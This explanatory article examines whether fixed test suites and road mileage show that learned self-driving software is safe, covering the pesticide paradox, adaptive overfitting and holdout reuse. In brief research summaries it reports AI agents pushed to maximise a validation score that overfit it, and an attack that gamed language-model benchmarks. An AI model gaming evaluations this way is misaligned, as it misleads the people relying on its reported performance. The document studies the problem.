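# Fixed test suites and road mileage as evidence that learned driving software is safe

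## What is a fixed test suite, and what is it meant to show about a driving system?

A fixed test suite is a set of traffic situations on which developers test successive versions of a self-driving system. Each situation specifies the exact speeds, distances and positions of everyone involved, and these stay the same when the software changes. Carmakers and the authorities that approve their vehicles use such suites, together with driving on real roads, as evidence that a system is safe enough for public streets. The practice comes from software engineering, where programmers who change one part of a program rerun old tests, called regression tests, to check that everything that used to work still does.

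### How learned driving software works

A self-driving car carries cameras and often radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, software turns their readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Traditionally, this software has four parts that run in sequence. Perception converts the raw readings into a list of objects, such as a car in the next lane, 25 metres ahead, moving at 30 km/h. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control works out the steering angle and brake pressure needed to follow them.

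Learned driving software gets its behaviour wholly or largely from models trained on data rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples, such as labelled camera images for a perception model or recordings of human driving for a planner. Developers can train each of the four parts separately and keep the chain, or train a single end-to-end model that takes in raw sensor data and outputs the path the car should follow.

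The argument for a single model is that in a chain of separate parts, each part's errors carry over to the next. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far to the right, prediction starts from the wrong position and planning leaves too little room. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this build-up of errors among the weaknesses of the modular design, along with parts that work towards different objectives and poor handling of rare situations. *BLUE* (2026) describes a shift in research from chained parts to end-to-end models, some of which also generate a written description of the scene, or a chain of reasoning, before the driving command.

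End-to-end models are harder for engineers to inspect than systems with separate parts. With separate parts, an engineer investigating a near miss can check the object list to see whether the cyclist was missing from it or whether the planner mishandled a cyclist who was there. An end-to-end model has no such list unless its designers add one. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* acknowledges that models going straight from images to actions, with no language in between, offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), calls them opaque and sensitive to distribution shifts, meaning conditions that differ from the training data.

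Neither design allows a reviewer to check the behaviour line by line. In a hand-written program, a rule such as "brake if the gap falls below two seconds" sits on a particular line, which the reviewer can compare with the written specification. In a trained model, the behaviour arises from all the weights together, and any one weight may affect many behaviours. There is also no written specification to check against, because nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of camera pixels, which is why developers turned to training. Reviewers therefore have to run the software and watch what the car does. Regression tests also matter more here than in ordinary programs, because retraining a model to handle one situation better can unintentionally change its behaviour in others.

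### From a sentence to an exact case

Every current driving system is designed to drive only in certain conditions, such as particular roads, weather and speeds, which its maker declares as its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, also includes geographical limits and times of day in the ODD. Testing concerns what can happen within the ODD.

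The unit of testing is the scenario, a description of how a traffic situation unfolds over time. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a standard definition in which a scenario is made up of scenes, each a snapshot of the surroundings and the road users in them. They list four levels of detail for scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. Menzel and colleagues set out the functional, logical and concrete levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), and the survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) credits Neurohr and colleagues with adding the abstract level.

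The functional scenario for a car cutting in is a single sentence: on a straight road, a slower car in the next lane moves into the space ahead of the tested car. Experts can discuss the scenario in this form, including whether it belongs in the tests.

The abstract scenario puts the same content, still without numbers, into a formal notation that a computer can process. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) quotes a definition that emphasizes relations, especially causal ones. For the cut-in, the scenario would specify that vehicle B starts ahead of vehicle A in the adjacent lane, travels more slowly, and forces A to respond by entering A's lane.

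A logical scenario adds numerical ranges. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) gives ranges for a lane-keeping system with a top speed of 60 km/h. The tested car travels at 20 to 60 km/h. The other car is up to 40 km/h slower, starts at most 60 metres ahead, and moves sideways at up to 3 metres per second.

A concrete scenario fixes every value. The tested car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 30, speeds that the association uses in one of its own examples. Let the gap be 25 metres and the sideways speed 1.8 metres per second. Now a simulator can run it, and that was the original point: *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) traces concrete scenarios to the need to specify traffic exactly enough for simulation. (The vocabulary is not quite uniform. Fraunhofer's *Intelligent Testing beyond Scenario Replay*,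 from the German research organisation, applies the word "abstract" to scenarios with ranges.)

*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that even a concrete scenario does not specify what the tested car does, so the outcome is also open. This makes a stored scenario useful for comparing software versions. If the other car cuts in exactly as it did last month and the rest of the test setup is also the same, a different outcome comes from the new software.

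The number of scenarios grows quickly when a logical scenario is turned into concrete ones. Suppose a tester varies the car's speed and the speed difference in steps of 10 km/h, the gap in steps of 5 metres and the sideways speed in steps of half a metre per second. The ranges above then yield 1,950 combinations, some of them physically impossible. Halving every step raises the count to 24,300. All of these combinations describe the same cut-in on a straight, dry road with one other car.

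A fixed test suite is always a selection of possible scenarios, and it can be very small. DGITM (2025), the transport directorate of the French government, has proposed requiring every system to be tested on around ten "essential" scenarios, most of them concrete. Developers' own collections can grow much larger because, according to the Japanese framework, developers can store scenarios in a database and reuse them in later phases of development and in new projects.

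### Three places to test, and what a pass means in each

Most scenario tests can run in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and a computer can repeat the same cut-in with small variations. A pass usually means that the simulated car did not collide, but some collisions are unavoidable. The Japanese framework uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions count as failures. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the cut-in dangerous, another 0.75 seconds before the car begins to slow, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. In the example, the gap closes at about 8.3 metres per second, so it shrinks by nearly 10 metres before braking starts and by roughly 17 in total before the two speeds match. If the gap starts at 25 metres, the careful driver avoids the crash, so a collision by the tested car is a fail.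 If it starts at 10 metres, the careful driver would crash too, and the framework requires only that the system keep trying to avoid the collision.

A simulated pass is also only as reliable as the simulator, and it may test less of the software than it appears to. Fraunhofer notes that a simulator can give the planner a ready-made list of objects in place of the perception part's output. This makes it easier to test prediction and planning on their own, but a pass then doesn't show whether the cameras would have picked up a car cutting in. An end-to-end model has no object list to replace, so the simulator has to generate realistic sensor data. To guard against simulations that make the software look safer than it is, the Japanese association requires developers to also run selected scenarios with a real vehicle and show that it does at least as well as the simulated one, for example by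 stopping with more room to spare.

On a closed track, the vehicle, its sensors and its brakes are real, while the other road users follow a plan. A pass means that this physical car met the requirement in this staged situation, on that surface and in that light. Track tests are slower and more expensive than simulation, so they cover few cases. Under the European Commission's regulation, manufacturers may use validated simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage, but not as a substitute for the physical tests it prescribes.

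On public roads the tester no longer controls the situation. Under the Commission's rules, the approval authority checks the car's overall behaviour in real driving, including whether it obeys traffic law. The tests as a whole must also confirm that the car doesn't hold up traffic and that it anticipates what others will do where lanes merge or pedestrians are near. A pass on the road test is partly a judgement about conduct, based on whatever happened during the drive, so a drive in which nobody cut in provides no evidence about how the car handles cut-ins.

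Regulators combine all three and increasingly treat them as parts of a larger argument. The first global rules for driverless systems, approved in June, require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. One of the two instruments containing the rules, a UN regulation on vehicle approval, is not yet in force. Under a notice issued on 30 July, it will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object (United Nations, 2026).

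### Finding faults and estimating safety

A developer may run a test to find problems to fix, while a regulator, or the same developer a month before launch, may run it to learn how safe the finished system is. Zhao and colleagues take this distinction between debug testing and acceptance testing from the software-testing literature. Both can use the same scenario, such as another car cutting in front, but the two purposes call for different ways of choosing scenarios.

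The best scenarios for finding faults are the ones most likely to break the software. They can be rare or contrived, as long as the failure they expose is real. The Japanese framework therefore concentrates its cut-in tests near the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions. Developers test at the boundary, then with gaps 1 and 2 metres longer, and take sparser samples 10 and 30 metres out.

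Estimating safety also requires the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real driving within the ODD. The ODD sets the limits of what the system may meet, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as an operational profile without the frequencies. Those frequencies can greatly change how often a system fails. Suppose a car fails in one of every thousand short-gap cut-ins and never in any other situation. It will fail about once every hundred days on a crowded urban motorway where it meets ten of them a day, but about once every 83 years on a quiet route where it meets one a month. More testing on the cut-in itself would not distinguish these two cases, so the share of tests passed is not the same as the probability of failure per scenario on the road.

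The Japanese suite uses frequency to decide which cases to include. The association measures real traffic, estimates how often each combination of speed and gap occurs, and regards those above a chosen threshold as reasonably foreseeable. But within the suite, a cut-in that happens every day can count as one test, the same as one barely above the threshold.

Driving real miles avoids this problem in principle, because nobody picks the scenarios and each one turns up at its natural frequency. Zhao and colleagues model mileage as a random sequence of concrete scenarios drawn from the operational profile. They conclude that mileage is better suited to acceptance testing, while scenario tests are closer to debugging. They don't treat the split as absolute, since road driving also uncovers faults, sometimes more usefully than scenario tests do, and a scenario suite can support an estimate of risk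 if the tester adds the missing frequencies. Those frequencies are hard to get, though, and they change as roads open and roadworks come and go.

Developers often use a stored suite to find faults, fix them, and then offer the improved pass rate on the same suite as a sign of safety. Boris Beizer, who wrote on software testing, described one problem with this, which he called the pesticide paradox. Each method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method cannot find. Learned software adds another problem, since its developers can retrain it using the results of the last test. These problems raise the question of whether a fixed suite keeps its value as evidence while the software changes and, if it doesn't, whether miles driven can take its place.

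## What is the pesticide paradox, and does it hold?

Beizer stated the pesticide paradox as a law in the second edition of his textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). He wrote that every method programmers use to prevent or find bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which ..." The passage appears in textarcana's *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (2011), an excerpt on GitHub.

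Beizer's second law, the complexity barrier, holds that the complexity of software, and therefore of its bugs, "grows to the limits of our ability to manage that complexity." He offered it in answer to the objection he expected, that the software at least keeps getting better. A team that gets its bugs under control then builds something more complicated. For example, a team whose car drives well on motorways moves on to city streets, where the car can fail in ways that no motorway test would reveal.

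Beizer also concluded from the paradox that test suites wear out, and he attributed this to programmers, who respond to bug reports by changing their habits to make fewer bugs of the kinds they know about. The better the reports and the more responsive the programmers, the faster the suite wears out. He added that a team without good statistics on its bugs cannot tell how worn its suite is. He told a cautionary tale about an unnamed company that ships release 3.4 as its best-tested product ever, but the release fails worse than any before it.

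### The textbook version

Many testers know a narrower claim, that the same test cases, run repeatedly, will eventually find no new defects. A tester's blog post, *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), takes this claim from the syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers. ISTQB has since softened it. The principle in its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) reads "Tests wear out", and the syllabus, citing Beizer, describes repeated tests as "increasingly ineffective in detecting new defects". ISTQB advises testers to change old tests and write new ones, except where repetition helps, such as in automated regression testing.

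Beizer's law is about test methods and doesn't depend on repetition. A simulator that bypasses perception, for instance, misses perception faults from the first run. The textbook claim concerns how one set of tests performs over time. A team could follow the textbook advice by writing new cut-in scenarios every month and still miss every perception fault, because the new scenarios all run in that same simulator. ISTQB's current wording is close to Beizer's corollary but leaves out his explanation that programmers adapt.

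### Three processes behind one metaphor

The simplest reason a suite stops finding faults is that developers have fixed all the faults it can trigger. The suite could never trigger the remaining faults, so they haven't grown immune to it. A reader made this point in a comment on *The plague of repetitiveness* (2009), a post on Google's testing blog.

A fixed test suite may also lose its effect as developers learn to avoid the mistakes it catches. The 2011 blog post quotes this version of the paradox from Rex Black, who writes on testing. How much the software improves depends on what the developers learn. Suppose a test cuts off the lidar signal for half a second and the planner crashes. One developer concludes that any sensor can drop out and writes all later code to handle that. Another adds a check for lidar gaps of half a second. Both developers' code will now pass the test, but only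 the first developer has made the car safer against a camera failure.

The program may also gain behaviour that no test exercises. If the suite was written when the car drove only on motorways, and developers later train the car to use roundabouts, it can pass every test without being tested on a roundabout.

Insects become resistant to a pesticide when a few of them survive the spray because of an inherited trait, and their offspring make up the next generation. Fixing the detectable faults resembles this only halfway. The survivors are indeed the faults that the suite cannot hit, but they don't breed. New behaviour has nothing to do with resistance, because the roundabout code would have arrived whether or not anyone ran the tests. Developer learning is the one process that fits the word in any real sense, since there the tests influence which faults come next. Even then the change happens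 in the developers and not in the bugs. (In learned software, training and the choice between candidate models can do the same without any developer intending it.)

### What a silent suite says about the remaining faults

If a program has 100 faults and a test suite can trigger 60 of them, the suite will find nothing once developers fix those 60 without introducing new ones, but 40 faults will remain. A new suite, independent of the first and with a 60% chance of triggering any given fault, would find about 24 of the 40 and leave about 16.

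The old suite would also have produced zero failures if the program had started with 60 faults, leaving none after the fixes, or with 1,060, leaving 1,000. As long as the fixes work, the result is zero in all three cases, so it confirms the 60 fixes but doesn't show how many faults remain. Meyer, in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), gives the general rule that a passing test is relevant to quality only if it failed before, because then it shows that a failure has gone.

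The fresh suite's results, however, can be used to estimate how many faults remain. If both suites have the same chance of triggering every fault, the drop from 60 finds to 24 means that 40% of the faults survived the first round, because 24 is 40% of 60. The first suite must then have caught the other 60%, so the software originally had 60 / 0.6 = 100 faults.

Assuming equal chances is generous, however, because Beizer expected the leftover bugs to be subtler. Suppose that 50 of the 100 faults are easy, with a 90% chance of being triggered by any suite, and 50 are hard, with a 30% chance. The first suite still finds 60 faults, 45 easy and 15 hard. That leaves 5 easy faults and 35 hard ones, and a fresh suite of the same kind finds only about 15 of them. A tester who assumed equal chances would calculate that the program began with 80 faults and that 5 are left, when in fact 25 are left,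 nearly all of them hard to find.

### The case for running the same tests again

Many testers think the paradox undervalues repeated tests. Meyer says that faults developers have corrected tend to come back, and he wants every failed run to become a permanent test. On this view, a test that has passed for years is still useful because it would detect an old fault that returned.

Testers often argue this point by comparing testing to crossing a minefield. Someone who keeps taking the same path will not find many mines. James Bach uses the comparison to argue for varied tests in *Reasons to Repeat Tests*, published by his testing firm, Satisfice, but he then lists ten exceptions. The first is regression, because a change to the product can make an old test useful again. Another is that some failures are intermittent, so one clean run doesn't rule them out.

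Microsoft's *The Minefield Myth (Part 1)*, a tester's post on the company's site, objects to the minefield analogy because in real projects the field keeps changing. A change in one module can break another that depends on it, which puts a new mine on a path that testers had already cleared. On Windows 95, for example, a fairly static set of acceptance tests kept finding regressions until the final weeks of the project because the code was still changing so much. Learned driving software also changes whenever its developers retrain it, so a fixed test suite can still find regressions.

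Figures from open-source projects support the regression argument. *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2017) studied 61 Java projects that used an online service to rebuild and retest the program after each change. Of more than 106,000 builds, 18% ended in a test failure. About 13% of these failures were flaky, meaning that the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Of the remaining failures, 74% came from real bugs and 26% from tests that were wrong or out of date. These figures imply that roughly one build in nine caught a real bug.

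That is a good result, but it doesn't cleanly measure what old tests achieve. The amount of test code more than tripled over the study period, so recent tests may account for many of the catches. Labuschagne and colleagues also dropped the fifth of projects with the most failures and the fifth with the fewest, which makes the 18% a poor guide to projects in general. Within the failed builds, only 0.38% of individual test runs failed, and the developers had no way of knowing beforehand which ones would fail.

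A regression test also enforces whatever behaviour it records, right or wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines tests that large language models write for programs that already contain a fault. Such a test can treat the faulty behaviour as correct and pass for as long as the fault remains. In a deliberately harsh experiment, the researchers injected faults into real projects and followed them through later changes. At the end, 83 to 92% of the faults still had a generated test enforcing them. The projects' own test suites caught at least 14 to 30% of the accumulated faults and at most 34 to 57%. The experiment does not model how faults build up in ordinary projects, but a driving test that takes the previous version's behaviour as correct would run the same risk.

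Another objection, often correct, is that fewer failures mean better software. In the example above, the program went from 100 faults to 40, and Beizer granted that the software improves. But the evidence for that improvement is the list of 60 fixes. If nobody changes the program, a second run without failures adds almost no evidence to the first, and a tenth adds even less. The improvement is therefore no reason to treat a rising pass rate as an estimate of the faults that remain.

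The 2011 blog post objects to the word "paradox", since it is not paradoxical that asking someone the same question many times will usually get you the right answer in the end. In ecology, the paradox is that spraying a pest can increase its numbers, because the poison upsets the balance between the pest and its predators. Rerunning a test suite does not create bugs, so the objection to the name is fair. But it does not affect Beizer's claim about the residue, which the post accepts as sensible.

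### How much evidence there is

Few studies have measured the decline. The most direct measurements come from *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (Feldt, 2013), which studied a system of more than a million lines of code at the telecoms company Ericsson. Engineers there had run 1,620 tests about 516,000 times over two and a half years, and Feldt lined up the logs by the age of each test. In the main set of tests, the average failure rate was 11.0% in a test's first year, 4.7% in its second, 1.3% in its third and 0.3% in its fourth. As a check, Feldt analysed a second set from a randomly chosen branch of the system, where the rate fell from 4.1% in the first year to 0.1% in the fourth. The failure rate took about a year to halve in the main set and a little over five months in the second.

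Ericsson's engineers stopped using only 6.4% of the tests in the main set and 1.0% in the second. They also ran tests more often as the tests aged, so the decline doesn't come from running older tests less.

The study fits the textbook version of the paradox well, but it covers only one system at one company. It also counts failing runs rather than separate faults, so a single fault left unfixed for a month can add a failure every night. New tests may also fail often at first because the features they check are unfinished. Part of the fall from 11.0% to 0.3% may therefore reflect features becoming stable rather than tests becoming less able to catch new faults.

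The best figures on the effect of new behaviour come from an insurance system at Munich Re. In *Did We Test Our Changes?* (2013), Eder, Hauptmann and colleagues followed the system for 14 months and two releases, and recorded which methods (small units of code) the developers had changed and which the tests had run. The developers changed or added 15% of the methods for each release. The tests ran only 44% of those in the first release and 45% in the second, largely because new features had few tests.

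Users then ran into bugs that needed 33 urgent fixes. Changed methods that no test had run accounted for 14 of them, although they made up less than a tenth of the code's methods. More than half of the methods were unchanged and had been run by the tests, and these accounted for none of the fixes. This is what one would expect if a test suite removes the bugs from the code it runs and the remaining bugs are elsewhere. But 33 fixes is a small number, as Eder and colleagues admit, and in the second release changed methods were almost as likely to have a bug when the tests had run them (0.19%) as when they hadn't (0.21%).

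The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. Another reader of Google's post reports comparing fixed tests with varied ones and finding the varied ones better every time on mature code, but gives no figures.

All of this evidence comes from conventional programs, and none of it isolates developer learning. Feldt's failure rates would fall whether Ericsson's programmers had fixed the faults that the tests could reach, become better programmers, or learned what the nightly tests checked. Separating these explanations would require running fresh tests on the same program and comparing the results with those of the old tests.

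## How does learned software adapt to the tests it is judged by?

Tests can influence later faults in learned driving software through the training data and the choice between candidate models, as well as through what developers learn from bug reports. Machine-learning researchers call it adaptive overfitting when scores on a reused test set improve because earlier scores guided development, but the gains do not carry over to new cases. If a team's pass rate climbs from 90% to 97% over a year, some of the climb may be adaptive overfitting, and the team can't find out how much by running the same suite again.

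### How a suite's content gets into the system

Learned software adapts to its tests most directly through its training data. If a car fails a stored cut-in scenario, for example, the developers might add that scenario to the next round of training, perhaps with near copies in which the gap or speed differs slightly. This is sensible engineering, because known failures are valuable training material. But the next time the suite runs, that cut-in only tests whether the software learned to handle an example it was trained on.

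Teams also use scores to choose between versions. Training is partly random, and a team may produce many candidates that differ in their starting weights, data mix or stopping point, then run them all on the suite and keep the one with the best score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, point out that the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, does this by checking the score after every pass through the training data and keeping the best version so far. The winner is chosen partly because it happens to suit the stored scenarios, even though they were never used to adjust its weights.

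Engineers also adjust many settings by hand. They may change how confident perception must be before the car brakes for an object, or how heavily a collision counts relative to lost time in the reward, the number that some training methods try to maximise. They keep a change if the suite score rises and undo it if the score falls. After a hundred such decisions, the settings reflect details of the stored scenarios that no engineer has looked at. Something similar happened in a contest on Higgs boson data on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its score on the public ranking. It came first there but eighth in the final ranking, which used data the organisers had held back.

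Test content can enter the training data before anyone runs a test if training and test scenarios come from the same logs. If a company cuts a twenty-minute drive into sixty clips and assigns them at random to training or testing, a test clip may show the same junction, parked cars and even cyclist as a training clip from a few seconds earlier. A model fitted closely to that street will pass, even if it can't cope with other junctions.

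A team could do all four things without meaning to deceive anyone, report its pass rate accurately, and still overstate how well the car will handle situations outside the suite.

### Why a repaired case may not be a learned skill

Suppose a car hits a white van that cuts in under a bridge. If the planner is hand-written, an engineer may find that the car reacts only when half of the other vehicle has crossed the lane marking, and lower that threshold to a quarter. A reviewer can read the new rule and see that it covers lorries as well as vans, on every road. A hand-written fix can also be too narrow, like the check for half-second lidar gaps, but the reviewer can see that in the code.

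With a learned planner, the developers instead add the failed scenario to the training data. Many different sets of weights would make the car brake in time. Some make it respond to any vehicle moving sideways towards its lane, as the developers want. Others make it respond to white vans or to the shadow of a bridge. Training does not favour the general solution unless the examples rule out the narrow ones, and near copies of the scenario with different gaps and speeds still contain the van and the bridge. The reviewer cannot tell which solution training has found by inspecting the weights or rerunning the repaired scenario, but could find out by testing the car on new cut-ins with different vehicles in different places.

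### How far luck can raise the best score

When the suite affects only the choice between versions, statistics sets a limit on the damage. Suppose a team has k candidates that are all equally good. Each has a true pass rate p, meaning the share it would pass of all the scenarios that could have been in the suite. The team runs every candidate on the same n independent scenarios. Each score then scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the best of them exceeds p by roughly

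√(2 ln(k) × p(1 − p) / n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The reason lies in the bell curve. The chance that one score lands z standard deviations or more above p shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). Among k candidates, the expected number that get this far is about k times as large, and it drops to one when z = √(2 ln k). The best score therefore tends to lie near that point.

With 1,000 scenarios, a true pass rate of 95% and 200 candidates, the standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points and √(2 ln 200) is about 3.3, so the best candidate scores about 2.2 points too high, at 97.2%. The formula slightly overestimates the excess, which averages just under 2 points. An excess of this size is large relative to the failure rate, since the best candidate shows about 28 failures per thousand when its true rate is 50. The suite results would make it look as if the team had nearly halved the failures,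 although all 200 candidates are equally good. Cutting the number of candidates to 20 only reduces the excess to 1.7 points, while using four times as many scenarios would halve the original excess.

The calculation assumes that the candidates are equally good and that failures are independent across candidates and scenarios. If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If they tend to fail the same scenarios, as versions of one model usually do, the excess shrinks because 200 candidates behave like a smaller number. Dependence between scenarios makes the excess larger. If the 1,000 scenarios are really 100 situations in ten variants each, and a candidate always passes or fails all ten together, the suite carries only as much information as 100 scenarios. A candidate with a true pass rate of 95% then has a 0.6% chance of passing all of them, so there is about a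 70% chance that at least one of 200 such candidates gets a perfect score.

The formula also assumes that the team fixes its candidates before seeing any scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that can produce a much larger error when this assumption fails. A contestant trying to guess thousands of hidden yes-or-no answers submits k lists of random guesses. Lists that score above half match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so the contestant keeps only those and combines their small advantages by taking a majority vote on each answer. The resulting list's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount that grows like √(k/n), rather than the √(ln(k)/n) that applies when candidates are fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 answers, using 4,000 for the public score. The final list scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and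 no better than chance on the other 8,000. An engineer who keeps every small change that raised the suite score also accumulates lucky results, though real changes are seldom pure guesses.

A contestant that sees only its scores can adapt to a test suite only to a limited extent. Training on the failed scenarios removes that limit, because a large enough model can memorise the right response to each one. It then passes the whole suite whatever its true pass rate, and a larger suite doesn't help if its failures go into training too. Fregonara and colleagues measured both effects on a simplified digit-recognition task. Eight small networks scored between 54% and 65% on test data that had not been used for training or tuning. Choosing their settings by the test score raised the results by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Training the same designs directly on the test data raised every score to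 exactly 100%.

### Limiting what a test reveals

Statisticians have proposed ways to reuse a test set safely by restricting what developers learn from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a test set that developers may consult only through a program called Thresholdout. For each question, such as how accurate a new model is, the program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so developers learn only that they have not overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

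Thresholdout can answer a very large number of questions about the holdout data, as long as few of them expose overfitting. To show the danger of an ordinary holdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so that no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They picked the 500 variables that seemed most related to the labels in both the training and the holdout data, and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on the holdout. When Thresholdout controlled access to the holdout, the same procedure gave a valid estimate of accuracy. In another run, where the data contained some real patterns, the procedure with Thresholdout still found them.

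The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, applies a similar idea to contest rankings. A contestant sees a new, rounded score only if an entry beats their previous best by a set margin; otherwise the old best stays on display. This hides small lucky gains, so nobody can build on them. The error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, at worst like the cube root of ln(k)/n, where k is the number of entries and n is the size of the test set. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the normal method, which suggests that honest contestants would lose little. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting with small samples, so the method needs a reasonably large test set.

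The Ladder can give less protection when software is judged on several criteria, as in driving, where a drive has to be lawful and smooth as well as free of collisions. The Ladder works because only a new record releases information, and records become rare. With several criteria there are many kinds of record, so one version may set the best mark for collisions and the next for progress through traffic. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that in the worst case the necessary size of the test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it is proportional to the square root of the number of submissions instead of the logarithm. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its final entry came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials.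 This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development, without a deliberate attack.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied a process that resembles repeated retraining. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the changes were accepted or rejected using a fixed evaluation set. Under the existing acceptance rules they compared, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement on new data. Their method, REUSE, reveals only whether it accepted a change and requires stronger evidence in later rounds. It accepted no false improvements, and the final program was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

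The evaluation set becomes less useful as it is reused, at a rate one can calculate. Suppose a team uses REUSE with 1,000 scenarios and one candidate per round, accepts a 5% risk of any error over the whole run, and allocates half of that risk to the decision to accept. If the old and new versions get different results on 50 scenarios, the new version must win 35 of those 50 in the first round. By the hundredth round, after ten accepted versions, even winning all 50 would not be enough, because a new version would need at least 70 wins and no losses. Sun and colleagues show that a comparable rise in the threshold is unavoidable for a whole class of such rules.

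All these methods are hard to apply to driving in practice because their guarantees hold only if developers learn nothing from the test set beyond the restricted answers. One of the main reasons for running the suite is to find out what went wrong in failed tests, and a team that replays a failed cut-in to do this learns far more than the restricted answers.

### Old benchmarks that held up

Adaptive overfitting has often been smaller in practice than the theory allows. The best-known evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had competed for almost a decade on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They ran old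 and recent models on both the original and new sets.

On new test images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. More recent models tended to lose less, although they came after the most tuning and should have lost the most if reuse of the old tests had caused the drop. Each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built the new ImageNet test from the photographs that human labellers had agreed on most, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. They could not rule out that reuse had lowered every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

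Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, shows contestants their score on one part and uses the other part once, for the final ranking. A systematic gap between the two scores would therefore suggest overfitting. Contests drew up to 35,000 entries, yet even among the top tenth of entries the gap was typically under 1 point of accuracy. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps. In one, the split was not properly random. The others had either very small test sets, such as one of 90 examples, or a set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

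*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring about the same site and concludes that contestants can easily overfit the public ranking. But it illustrates this partly with the contests that had the largest gaps, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

Two experiments from 2026 helped explain the earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and chose their settings either by the test score or by separate data. Using the test score raised the average result by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the model and task. When every model had this advantage, only two pairs of near-equal models swapped places in the rankings. When only one model had it at a time, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. However, they tried 30 random settings per run, whereas an engineer would use earlier scores to guide later choices.

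In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, with validation scores from earlier attempts as their only feedback. Another program then condensed each agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data. The rebuilt models mostly performed as well as the originals. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens has little room for quirks of the validation data, which may be why reusing that data did so little harm. When the agents had access to the validation data itself and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents could not reproduce these gains from short prompts.

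### Whether the conditions hold for driving

The reassuring results probably apply to a driving team that keeps a large, varied suite out of training and uses it only to compare versions. Such a team can expect its choice of model to be sound and its pass rate to be slightly too high. But stored driving suites often don't meet those conditions.

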